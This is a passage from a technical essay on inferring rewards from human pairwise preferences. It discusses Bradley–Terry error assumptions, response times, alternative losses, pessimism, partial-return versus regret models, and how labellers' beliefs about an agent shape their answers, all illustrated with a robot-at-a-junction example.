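The person's answers depend only on β times the utility gap between the actions. If they pick the better action 88% of the time, the gap is 2 when β is 1 and 4 when β is ½. Kaufmann and colleagues note that β can't be recovered from the comparisons without a known reward function to calibrate against. Designers commonly set β to 1, so a gap of 1 means the person picks the better action 73% of the time.

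Other assumptions about mistakes change the estimate too. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer completely at random 10% of the time and follow the Bradley–Terry model otherwise. People then choose the ledge with probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), so choosing it 88 times out of 100 implies a gap d of about 2.5.

Large gaps are particularly hard to measure. Suppose the person's utilities at the junction equal the long-run totals of 9, 7 and 0, and β is 1. They would choose stopping over the road about once in 1,100 comparisons, and stopping over the ledge about once in 8,100. A hundred answers would probably be unanimous in both cases, so they couldn't be used to tell a gap of 7 from a gap of 9.

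Bradley–Terry utilities reflect how often a person picks the worse option, so they are not on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, which reflects the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person and a bold one could make equally many mistakes, even though their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities would differ.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress a more basic problem, which is that without any assumption about the errors, we can't even tell from choices which option has the higher utility. Suppose the road's utility is 1 higher than the ledge's. In 88% of cases, the person's error favours the ledge by 1.5, so the ledge looks better by 0.5 and they pick it. In the other 12%, they vividly imagine a fall and the error favours the road by 11. These errors average out to zero, but the Bradley–Terry model would estimate that the ledge's utility is about 2 higher than the road's.

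To remedy this, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording how long each answer takes. People decide faster when the difference between the options seems large, so in this example the person would choose the road quickly and the ledge slowly. If, for every time limit, the person has chosen the ledge within that limit at least as often as the road, then the ledge's utility is at least as high, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The example fails this test, so the analyst knows not to trust the majority.

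Response times also help estimate the size of the gap in utility, since two people who both choose the ledge may take one second or ten. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses them to estimate utilities from fewer questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that using response times with choices worked clearly better than using choices alone in tests with preferences between images. However, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the standard datasets for language models don't yet include response times.

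### What the model assumes about mistakes

In its usual form, the model assumes that errors are independent, equally large in every state and for every person, and unaffected by the other available options.

Some errors that aren't independent are harmless, because they shift the impression of both actions equally and cancel out. But a person who hasn't noticed a loose stone on the ledge will make the same mistake in all 100 comparisons, and the loss treats them as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Pairs taken from a single ranking aren't independent either, because they overlap. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied rankings that follow the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model. They found that splitting the rankings into pairs still led to the right utilities, but fitting each ranking as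 a whole gave more precise estimates from the same amount of data.

Equal error sizes are a stronger assumption. If fog doubles the errors at one junction, a labeller with a true utility gap of 2 chooses the ledge only 73% of the time, and a system that keeps β at 1 will estimate a gap of 1. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work that lets β vary with the question and the labeller, and experiments in which estimating β improved the learned reward. The assumption can also affect conclusions about rationality. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a dataset of risky choices that seemed to contradict expected utility when the analysts assumed equal errors, but not when they let the errors vary.

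When many people contribute answers, the "errors" may be disagreements. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator always gives the same answer, and the randomness comes entirely from who is asked. So if 88 people always choose the ledge and 12 always choose the road, the estimated gap is 2, which describes none of them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons gives a single score that depends partly on how the designer sampled and combined the answers, rather than a neutral human preference. Collecting more pairs may not help, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise answers alone can't identify the different types of annotator who gave them. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that wrong assumptions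 about how annotators choose can produce badly tuned policies.

The assumption about other options goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it, the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever else is available. Suppose the junction has a second road identical to the first. With a gap of 2, the model predicts that the ledge's share falls from 88% to 79%, because each road keeps the same odds against the ledge. A person who saw the roads as interchangeable would probably still choose the ledge 88% of the time. The discrepancy matters only when a system also learns from choices among more than two actions.

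### Recent tests

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. Recent experiments test parts of it.

The prediction of *strong stochastic transitivity* doesn't depend on the exact shape of the errors. If the ledge beats the road at least half the time and the road beats stopping at least half the time, then the ledge should beat stopping at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this on language models' choices, including in moral dilemmas, and rejected it in nearly all cases. More random noise around a single ranking wouldn't explain the result. The finding applies directly to systems that use a language model as the judge, but people may behave differently.

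*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested human participants. The experimenters taught some of them to compare pieces of behaviour by total reward and others to compare them by regret, and the participants' answers moved towards the rule they had learned. How well a model fits therefore depends partly on what the designer tells people before they answer. The experimenters measured fit by cross-entropy over a range of scale parameters. Because this measure assumes logistic errors, they also counted how many answers each rule predicted correctly when applied without noise. The study is better evidence about what people compare than about how their errors are distributed.

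### Other ways to score a fit

Wirth and colleagues list several alternatives to the logistic loss. The table applies four of them to the ledge and the road. In the table, d is the estimated gap in favour of the action the person chose. In the row that uses Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, each error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Loss | Penalty for one answer | Estimated gap from 88 of 100 | Estimated gap from 100 of 100 |
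|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | −log σ(d) | 1.99 | Grows without limit |
| Cumulative normal (Thurstone) | −log Φ(d/√2) | 1.66 | Grows without limit |
| Ranking margin | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | Any gap of 1 or more |
| 0/1 | 1 if d ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | Any positive gap | Any positive gap |

The logistic and normal models both use the error rate, but the normal model penalises surprising answers more heavily. If the estimated utility gap is 6 in favour of the action the person rejected, the penalty is 6.0 under the logistic model and 11.4 under the normal one. A single careless click can therefore distort the normal fit much more.

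The ranking margin only requires the preferred action to come out ahead by 1. The gap is 1 whether the person chose the ledge 60 times or 88 times, so this method discards the error rate, and the margin is an arbitrary unit. The 0/1 loss counts misordered pairs. That fits the idea of an ordering best, but Wirth and colleagues note that it is hard to optimise because it doesn't measure how badly an estimate violates an answer.

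Sun and colleagues argue that a system choosing the best response needs only the correct order of utilities, not their magnitudes. In more than 12,000 experimental runs, they compared Bradley–Terry models with ordinary binary classifiers and found the classifiers a workable alternative. Their argument doesn't extend to a system that averages utilities over uncertain outcomes or adds them up along a trajectory, because those calculations need more than the order.

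### From estimates to a choice of action

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, a system has only a limited number of answers. Zhu and colleagues work out how accurate its estimates will be when U(s,a) is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate from n same-state comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

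‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where C is a constant, B caps the size of the weights and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. Leaving aside the λ term, four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and more features require more data. The number γ shrinks roughly exponentially as the largest utility the model allows grows, which makes the bound much looser. This matches the difficulty of measuring large gaps.

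The double bars denote a weighted distance that gives most weight to errors in directions where the compared actions differed, and almost none to the rest. If the two paths in each pair in the dataset had the same width, the estimated weight on width could be badly wrong without violating the bound. The guarantee therefore covers only comparisons like those in the dataset, but a policy may consider any action.

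Suppose the junction has a fourth action, jumping across a gap. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of the ledge with the road but only one of the jump with the road, in which the person happened to choose the jump. Because the jump was chosen in its only comparison, its estimated utility rises to whatever cap the designer set. A policy that picks the highest estimate will then jump, even after another thousand comparisons of the ledge with the road. Zhu and colleagues prove that this type of failure can persist by constructing a problem with four actions in which the policy's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 however many comparisons the system collects. In their simulations, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated weights became more accurate by the measure above, but the policy didn't improve.

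Their solution is *pessimism*, which scores each policy by its worst case among all the sets of weights that the error bound allows, then picks the policy with the best score. Because comparisons only reveal differences, the scores are relative to a reference point, such as a common action. For example, if the road is the reference, the ledge might have an estimated advantage of 2 with a margin of error of 0.3, and the jump an estimated advantage of 5 with a margin of error of 6. Their worst cases are then 1.7 and −1, so the robot takes the ledge. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

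Pessimism may keep the robot from ever trying the jump, even if the jump really is the best action. The guarantee is useful only when the comparisons cover the actions that the best policy would take, though they needn't cover all the others. Zhu and colleagues also see their result as justifying the common practice of keeping the new policy close to the original one when training language models.

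These results treat each choice as a one-off. The same bound on the estimated weights holds if the person compares optimal action values, Q*, and with good coverage the robot can pick the action with the highest estimate. With poor coverage, pessimism is harder to apply because the robot would need a worst-case value for every policy it considers, while comparisons of Q* only limit the value of taking an action and then acting optimally.

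## Does the comparison order immediate rewards or long-term values?

A person who says the ledge is better than stopping could mean that stepping onto the ledge is more rewarding in itself or that it leads to a better result. The Bradley–Terry model fits either meaning because it relates the answers to a number U(s,a) without specifying what that number measures. The designer has to choose a meaning, and the choice can change the ranking. At the junction, immediate reward ranks stopping (0) above the ledge (−1) and the road (−3), while Q* ranks the ledge (9) above the road (7) and stopping (0).

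Some people give later rewards only partial weight, which can produce a third ranking. Suppose a person multiplies the second step's reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The ledge is then worth −1 + 10γ and the road −3 + 10γ. If γ is 0.2, these values are 1 and −1, so the person ranks the ledge first, stopping second and the road last. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that designers can't observe a rater's discount factor, and that people don't usually discount at a constant rate.

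### Short-term and long-term preferences

Wirth and colleagues distinguish short-term action preferences, which order immediate rewards, from long-term ones, which order expected totals. Short-term preferences require no forecasting but are of little use to a system. Suppose a person ranks the actions at the junction by immediate reward (stop, ledge, road) and, on the ledge, prefers going carefully to hurrying. They would give the same answers if the careful walk and the end of the road each gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 10. But the robot should take the ledge with the original rewards and stop with the lower ones, which bring the ledge's total to −0.5 and the road's to −2.5. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because none asks the person to weigh a loss at the junction against a gain on the ledge.

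Short-term preferences between states have the same problem. They don't show whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one, as Wirth and colleagues note.

Long-term preferences are harder to give because the person has to do this weighing first. Fürnkranz and colleagues make this easier by supplying a policy and sampling what happens when the robot takes each action and then follows that policy. The person can compare those samples without knowing the optimal policy, but the answers then rank actions by their values under the supplied policy, which may differ from Q*. If the robot hurries on the ledge under that policy, the road ranks first and the ledge last.

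### Partial return and regret

Most research on learning rewards from human comparisons uses segments instead of single actions, and the same question arises there. The usual assumption is that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each segment. If R(τ) is the partial return of segment τ and σ is the logistic function, then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)),

with the scale parameter set to 1. Nothing that happens before or after the segment matters.

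Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead. When every action has a certain result, the regret of a segment is

regret(τ) = V*(start) − [R(τ) + V*(end)],

where V*(start) and V*(end) are the optimal values of the segment's first and last states. The bracket is the best total still achievable after the segment, including what the segment has earned. Regret is therefore the amount that the segment's actions have thrown away. People are more likely to prefer the segment with less of it:

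P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)).

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have no regret, but the steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot receives −2 in reward and ends up two steps further from the goal. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the steps towards the goal. Knox and colleagues also give an example in which the two models predict opposite preferences. One car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial return model predicts a preference for the first, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, while the regret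 model predicts a preference for the second.

Regret also shows which step was the mistake. If the robot takes the ledge and hurries, its regret is 9 − (−21) = 30. Stepping onto the ledge was optimal, so all 30 comes from hurrying.

When outcomes are uncertain, the formula above can penalise a good decision for bad luck. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret in general as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s,a) over the steps of the segment, which is the negated sum of the optimal advantages. Because Q* averages over all possible outcomes, luck does not affect an action's regret. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, so its regret is zero even when it loses. A person who compares partial returns without error ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. They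 would give the same ranking if the reward for winning were only 9, although the safe action would then be the better choice.

### When the segment is a single action

For two actions a and b in the same state s, the partial return model reduces to

P(a ≻ b at s) = σ(r(s,a) − r(s,b)).

For the regret model, the difference in regret is

[V*(s) − Q*(s,b)] − [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b).

The state value V*(s) appears in both brackets and cancels, which leaves

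P(a ≻ b at s) = σ(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)).

The two models thus become Wirth and colleagues' short-term and long-term action preferences, with Bradley–Terry errors added.

The cancellation also means that ranking actions by Q* gives the same order as ranking them by optimal advantage. The ledge and the road have action values of 9 and 7 and advantages of 0 and −2, so the gap is 2 either way. The person can therefore judge how well things will turn out or how good the decision is, and the ranking will be the same. The action values and advantages of any other policy also give matching rankings, since the advantage subtracts the same state value from every action.

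Advantage and Q* can rank actions differently when the states differ. At a dead end where the robot can only stop, for a reward of 0, stopping has an advantage of 0 because it is the best available action. Taking the road at the junction has an advantage of −2, so it ranks below stopping at the dead end by advantage. But it ranks higher by Q*, with a value of 7 compared with 0. The annotator's marks on chess moves and on chess positions differ in the same way.

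At the junction, the two models make these predictions:

| Comparison | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge preferred to road | 88% | 88% |
| Ledge preferred to stopping | 27% | 99.99% |
| Road preferred to stopping | 5% | 99.9% |

The person chose the ledge over the road 88 times out of 100, which fits both models perfectly. Both routes lead to a further reward of 10, so they differ by the same amount in immediate reward as in long-term value. Only the comparisons with stopping distinguish the models, because stopping leads to no further reward. A designer who wants to know which quantity people are comparing should therefore ask about actions whose next states differ in value.

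### A test on human preferences

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants first learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Because the experimenters knew the true rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of any stretch of driving.

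Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The experimenters deliberately included many pairs for which the models predict different preferences. Of 143 participants, they excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model gave the answers people chose a probability of about 56% (as a geometric mean) and the partial return model about 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Both were rather weak predictors, on pairs that were often hard. Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people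 still tended to favour the segment with the better change in state value, with correlations of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that people were looking beyond the rewards in the segment.

A more flexible model, which gave separate weights to the three parts of regret, reduced the loss to 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, it gave the value of the final state a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state a weight of −0.53, where the regret model requires 1 and −1. People apparently took almost full account of where a segment led, but only about half account of where it began. This doesn't affect same-state comparisons, because the starting value cancels.

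The setting may have encouraged people to look ahead, because they knew the aim was to make as much money as possible and had played the game from beginning to end before judging any segments. A labeller who has only seen short clips of an unfamiliar robot might behave differently. The segments were also longer than one action, so applying the result to single-action comparisons requires a small extrapolation.

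### Can people be taught to compare something else?

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change what people compare, mostly in the same delivery game. In the first experiment, they showed some participants each segment's partial return and others its regret, without telling them to use it. In the second, already mentioned, they trained people to choose by one of the two quantities. In the third, they used the same training but then collected preferences in a space-themed game with different rewards. In the fourth, they changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

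The table gives the share of answers that each rule predicted correctly when applied without noise. "Influenced" refers to the group that the experimenters steered towards that rule.

| Experiment | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
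| Training, then a new game | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Question wording | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The last three experiments are the most relevant here, because both segments in each pair started from the same state. The value of that state cancels in the comparison, even for longer segments, so the experimenters left it out of the training. They taught regret as the "biggest possible final score", meaning the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. For a single move with a certain result, this score equals Q*. The control groups in the training and wording experiments had seen only the score so far while they practised, but their answers still fitted regret better.

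People could learn to judge by partial return, but they didn't fully accept it. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Regret was harder to apply, though. In the experiment with the new game, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused and were less confident that they could work out the right quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had no effect there because of fatigue, though the control group already followed regret fairly closely.

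A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel exit, so a good decision could have a bad result. The experimenters used two wordings of the question to steer some people towards judging the decision and others towards judging the actual result. Neither wording significantly shifted answers towards its target. The wording meant to focus people on results ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead shifted their answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

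Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The significance tests treat their several hundred answers as independent observations, which probably makes the smaller effects look more certain than they are. The large effects of training and regret's consistent lead in the control groups are harder to dismiss.

### Earlier evidence from ratings of single actions

Researchers had already faced this question when they let people train robots with praise and criticism. This feedback is closer to an action preference than feedback on a three-move segment is, because it concerns one action at a time, but the person rates the action instead of comparing it with another.

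Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that people used the reward signal both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide what it would do next. A learning algorithm that treats every signal as a grade for the last action will wrongly apply this guidance to that action.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined how much a learner should discount future human reward in tasks that end when it reaches a goal. People tend to give more positive than negative feedback, which leads to what Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem. If a trainer praises each sensible step, a robot that discounts future praise only slightly can collect the most praise by walking in a circle and never reaching the goal. Heavy discounting removes this incentive because the robot then acts mostly on the praise for its next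 step. Wirth and colleagues conclude from this study and one other that feedback about immediate reward is hard to use, and that designers should prefer feedback about the expected long-term result.

People's feedback also depends on what the robot usually does. In experiments that MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people's numerical feedback varied with the learner's current policy. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people watched policies that the experimenters had set up in advance to be good, average or bad. A trainer who does this can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then criticise it once the robot has learned to do better.

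An advantage behaves in the same way. Suppose the robot would always go carefully on the ledge, but currently stops at the junction. The state value under its policy is 0, so taking the road has an advantage of 7 and deserves praise. Once the robot has learned to take the ledge, the state value is 9 and the road has an advantage of −2. MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm called COACH on this idea. It uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage under the current policy, and they used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to tasks in the video game Minecraft, learning from raw images.

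A same-state comparison avoids this changing baseline. Taking the road is worth 7 more than stopping both before and after the robot learns to take the ledge, because the state value cancels out. The action values can still change if the robot's later behaviour changes, for instance if it starts to hurry on the ledge.

### The case for partial return

Partial return remains the more common assumption, although regret fits people's answers better. Its main advantage is that it is much easier to compute. Computing regret requires the optimal values under the estimated reward function, which change whenever the estimate changes, so in principle the system must solve the whole task again at each training step. Knox and colleagues avoided this in the delivery game by calculating in advance how about 70 different policies would behave and using the best of them to approximate the optimal values.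 This worked on a small grid with six reward features, but it was slower than using partial return, and the loss fluctuated during training. Larger tasks would need better approximations.

With enough data, the simpler partial return assumption may also do well enough. When Knox and colleagues trained on large portions of their human dataset, both the partial return and regret models led to near-optimal driving, and regret had a clear advantage only with fewer comparisons. But this result depended on a second round of data, collected only to help the partial return model. With the first round alone, that model led to driving worse than choosing moves at random.

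The two models are identical when both segments start in the same state, every action has a deterministic result, and both segments continue to the end of the episode. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, so only the sums of rewards remain. If the person at the junction sees the complete careful walk along the ledge and the complete trip along the road, they can add up 9 and 7 without forecasting anything. The simplest case is a single action that ends the episode, because its reward is its action value. Answering a question is an example if the conversation ends with the response.

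*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT, where people compare single responses and the system learns a score from their choices. The training then treats each response as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the score is an immediate reward, this is hard to justify in longer conversations, because it ignores how a response affects what follows. If people judge by regret, the score is an estimate of the advantage and already includes those later effects, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. The calculation is the same under both interpretations, which may help explain why methods that assume partial return work so well even though people don't seem to judge that way. However, using an advantage as if it were a reward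 can cause other problems.

Judgements of immediate results can also contain information that judgements of decisions lack. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where preferences based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. They suggest collecting both kinds of preference and labelling each one by kind for the algorithm.

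Finally, the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. A passenger can reliably report that one turn was smoother than another, but may not know which turn leads to the faster route. If the designer asks the passenger which turn was better and records the answer as an ordering of Q*, the system will learn to choose smoother turns even when they lead to a slower route.

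## What does the person have to believe about the world and the agent?

When a person ranks actions by their long-term results, the answer depends on what they expect as well as what they want. At the junction, the ledge is worth 9 only if the robot goes carefully. If the person expects the robot to hurry with probability p, the ledge is worth

(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−21) = 9 − 30p,

while the road is still worth 7. Suppose the robot hurries one time in five. The ledge is then worth 3, and the person prefers the road by 4. They would prefer the ledge by 2 if they trusted the robot completely, although the rewards are the same in both cases. The preference flips where 9 − 30p = 7, which is at p = 1/15. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the person chooses the ledge over the road 88% of the time when p is 0, half the time when p is 1/15 and only 2% of the time when p is 1/5.

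A system with a wrong model of a person's beliefs will also infer the wrong goals. Suppose it is given every reward except the one for going carefully on the ledge, and it estimates from the person's answers that the road is ahead by 4. If it assumes that the person expects the best possible behaviour, it will infer a reward of 4 for the careful walk, because −1 + 4 = 3. If it is given a reward of 10 for the careful walk, it can infer instead that the person expects the agent to hurry one time in five. Both explanations fit the answers perfectly.

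Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from what people do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that choices in a state reveal only differences between action values, and these are too few to determine someone's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. A common solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Occasionally an analyst who knows the rewards can work out the beliefs instead. They cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed winning a game is worth 1 and losing it 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then estimate how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

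### Beliefs about the agent

The regret model assumes that people judge actions as if the agent will behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal policy with whatever policy the person imagines the agent will follow after training. If Â is the advantage under this imagined policy, their *belief-based preference model* is

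P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(β[Σ γᵗÂ(sₜ,aₜ) over τ₁ − Σ γᵗÂ(sₜ,aₜ) over τ₂]),

where γ is the discount factor and t counts the steps. For two actions in the same state, the state value cancels as it does in the regret model, leaving

P(a ≻ b at s) = σ(β[Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b)]),

where Q̂ is the action value under the imagined policy. For the ledge, Q̂ is 9 − 30p.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between a safe action, which has a return of 0, and a risky one. The risky action leads to a state where the agent chooses between winning and losing, and its expected return is also 0 if the agent wins half the time. A person who expects the agent to win will prefer the risky action. If the agent then loses more often than it wins, training on that preference produces a worse policy than taking the safe action. A person who is too pessimistic makes the opposite mistake and gives up a likely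 win. Only the agent's own choice may be random in this example, but the person still faces a risk because they can influence the agent only at the first step.

Dandekar and colleagues define the person's ideal belief by its consequences. Each possible way of answering a fixed, finite set of comparisons leads to some trained policy. A belief is ideal if it leads the person to give the answers that produce the best of these policies. That policy may be far from optimal if there are few comparisons or the agent has physical limits. With unlimited error-free comparisons and an agent that can carry out any policy, the person should assume optimal behaviour.

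Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal as an accurate belief about the agent's capabilities, but their definition requires less. Suppose the robot's motors make it hurry one time in five, whatever it learns. The road is then the best answer, and anyone who expects the robot to hurry more than one time in fifteen will give that answer, including someone who expects it to hurry half the time.

They also bound the damage from a wrong belief. Let δ be the difference between the person's Q̂ and the ideal one for a single action in a single state, and let J be a policy's expected total discounted reward. If the person compares single steps without error and training produces a policy that obeys every answer, then

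J(trained policy) ≥ J(best attainable policy) − δ/(1 − γ).

A wrong belief matters only if it leads the person to rank the wrong action first. The agent then loses at most δ each time it visits that state, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). An appendix gives a tighter version that counts the expected visits. The robot visits the junction only once, so its loss there should be at most δ. For example, suppose the robot will always go carefully, but the person expects it to hurry one time in five. The person then values the ledge at 3 instead of 9. Here δ is 6, and the robot loses 2 by choosing the road.

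However, the proof assumes that the ideal belief gives the true action values, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the robot will always go carefully and the person expects it to hurry 7% of the time. They value the ledge at 6.9 and choose the road, again for a loss of 2. But someone whose belief led them to value the ledge at just over 7 would have given the right answer, so that belief counts as ideal too. When several beliefs are ideal, Dandekar and colleagues measure δ from the nearest one, which makes it about 0.1, far less than the loss. The bound is sure to hold only if δ measures the distance from the true values.

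### Does the belief change the result, or the answers?

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect on training by simulating an agent on a 7 × 7 grid with two cliff squares on the edge between its start and its goal. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, which represented any limit on its abilities. A simulated labeller compared trajectories using the belief-based model and a possibly wrong assumption about the rate of random moves. The table shows the average return after training.

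| Rate the labeller assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best return in three of the four columns, though at an actual rate of 0.3 its confidence interval overlapped with the one for assuming a perfect agent. When the agent was very clumsy, labellers who assumed it was perfect taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. But more accurate beliefs didn't always help. At an actual rate of 0.1, assuming a perfect agent worked better than the correct belief, and at 0.5 it worked better than assuming 0.1. The results support the claim that assuming optimal behaviour can be a mistake. They can't show that real people consult such beliefs, because the simulated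 labellers were programmed to.

Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The faster driving would be more dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly.

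The experimenters recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks, and randomly dropped eight more to get three groups of 46. They averaged each person's answers, keeping only those given with extremely high confidence. The three groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, meaning that if we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the more cautious average. The control group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

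This is reasonable evidence that people's beliefs about an agent can affect their preferences, but a crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. To check for this, the experimenters asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn. A language model rated how safe the answers made the car sound, and the ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. That suggests the video changed people's opinion of this car, though it doesn't rule out a broader effect. Discarding less confident answers could also have biased the comparison if the videos affected confidence. Participants judged whole clips, so the effect may be larger or smaller for single actions.

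Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that the samples of behaviour must be representative, since a designer could otherwise manipulate the answers by hiding failures. Even representative samples can mislead labellers if the agent later improves. If a robot hurries half the time early in training, the ledge is worth −6, so a person who has watched it will prefer stopping. That answer stays in the dataset after the robot has learned to go carefully.

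### A separate place for expectations

A person can also be wrong about the world, which can change their preferences. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. One trajectory takes a single step to the left, and another takes two steps. Someone who thinks there is a dead end on the left will prefer the two steps if those bring the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who wants the same thing but thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the single step. The partial return model, which counts only the rewards within each trajectory, predicts that both people will choose the single step because its total reward is higher.

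Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare the *bootstrapped return*,

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

which is the reward collected along the trajectory plus the person's own estimate V of what will follow from its last state. The estimate doesn't have to be correct. In the grid example, the two people have the same r, but the one who believes in wrapping gives the left edge a much higher V.

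The regret model can't make this distinction. It represents each action by one number, the advantage, which already combines the reward with its expected consequences. Suppose the person believes that the grid wraps around, but the system's model of the grid has walls. The system interprets the person's preferences as if the person knew about the walls, so it explains a preference for moving left by inferring that something valuable is there. A robot that follows the learned advantages then does what would be best in the world the person imagines, and walks into the wall.

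### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove from two axioms that the bootstrapped return can recover a person's goals. The axioms concern preferences between partial trajectories, which a designer can ask about, and preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories, which express what the person ultimately wants.

- *Reward representation*: some reward function r expresses the person's preferences between the lotteries. They weakly prefer one lottery to another exactly when the difference in expected discounted reward is at least zero in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
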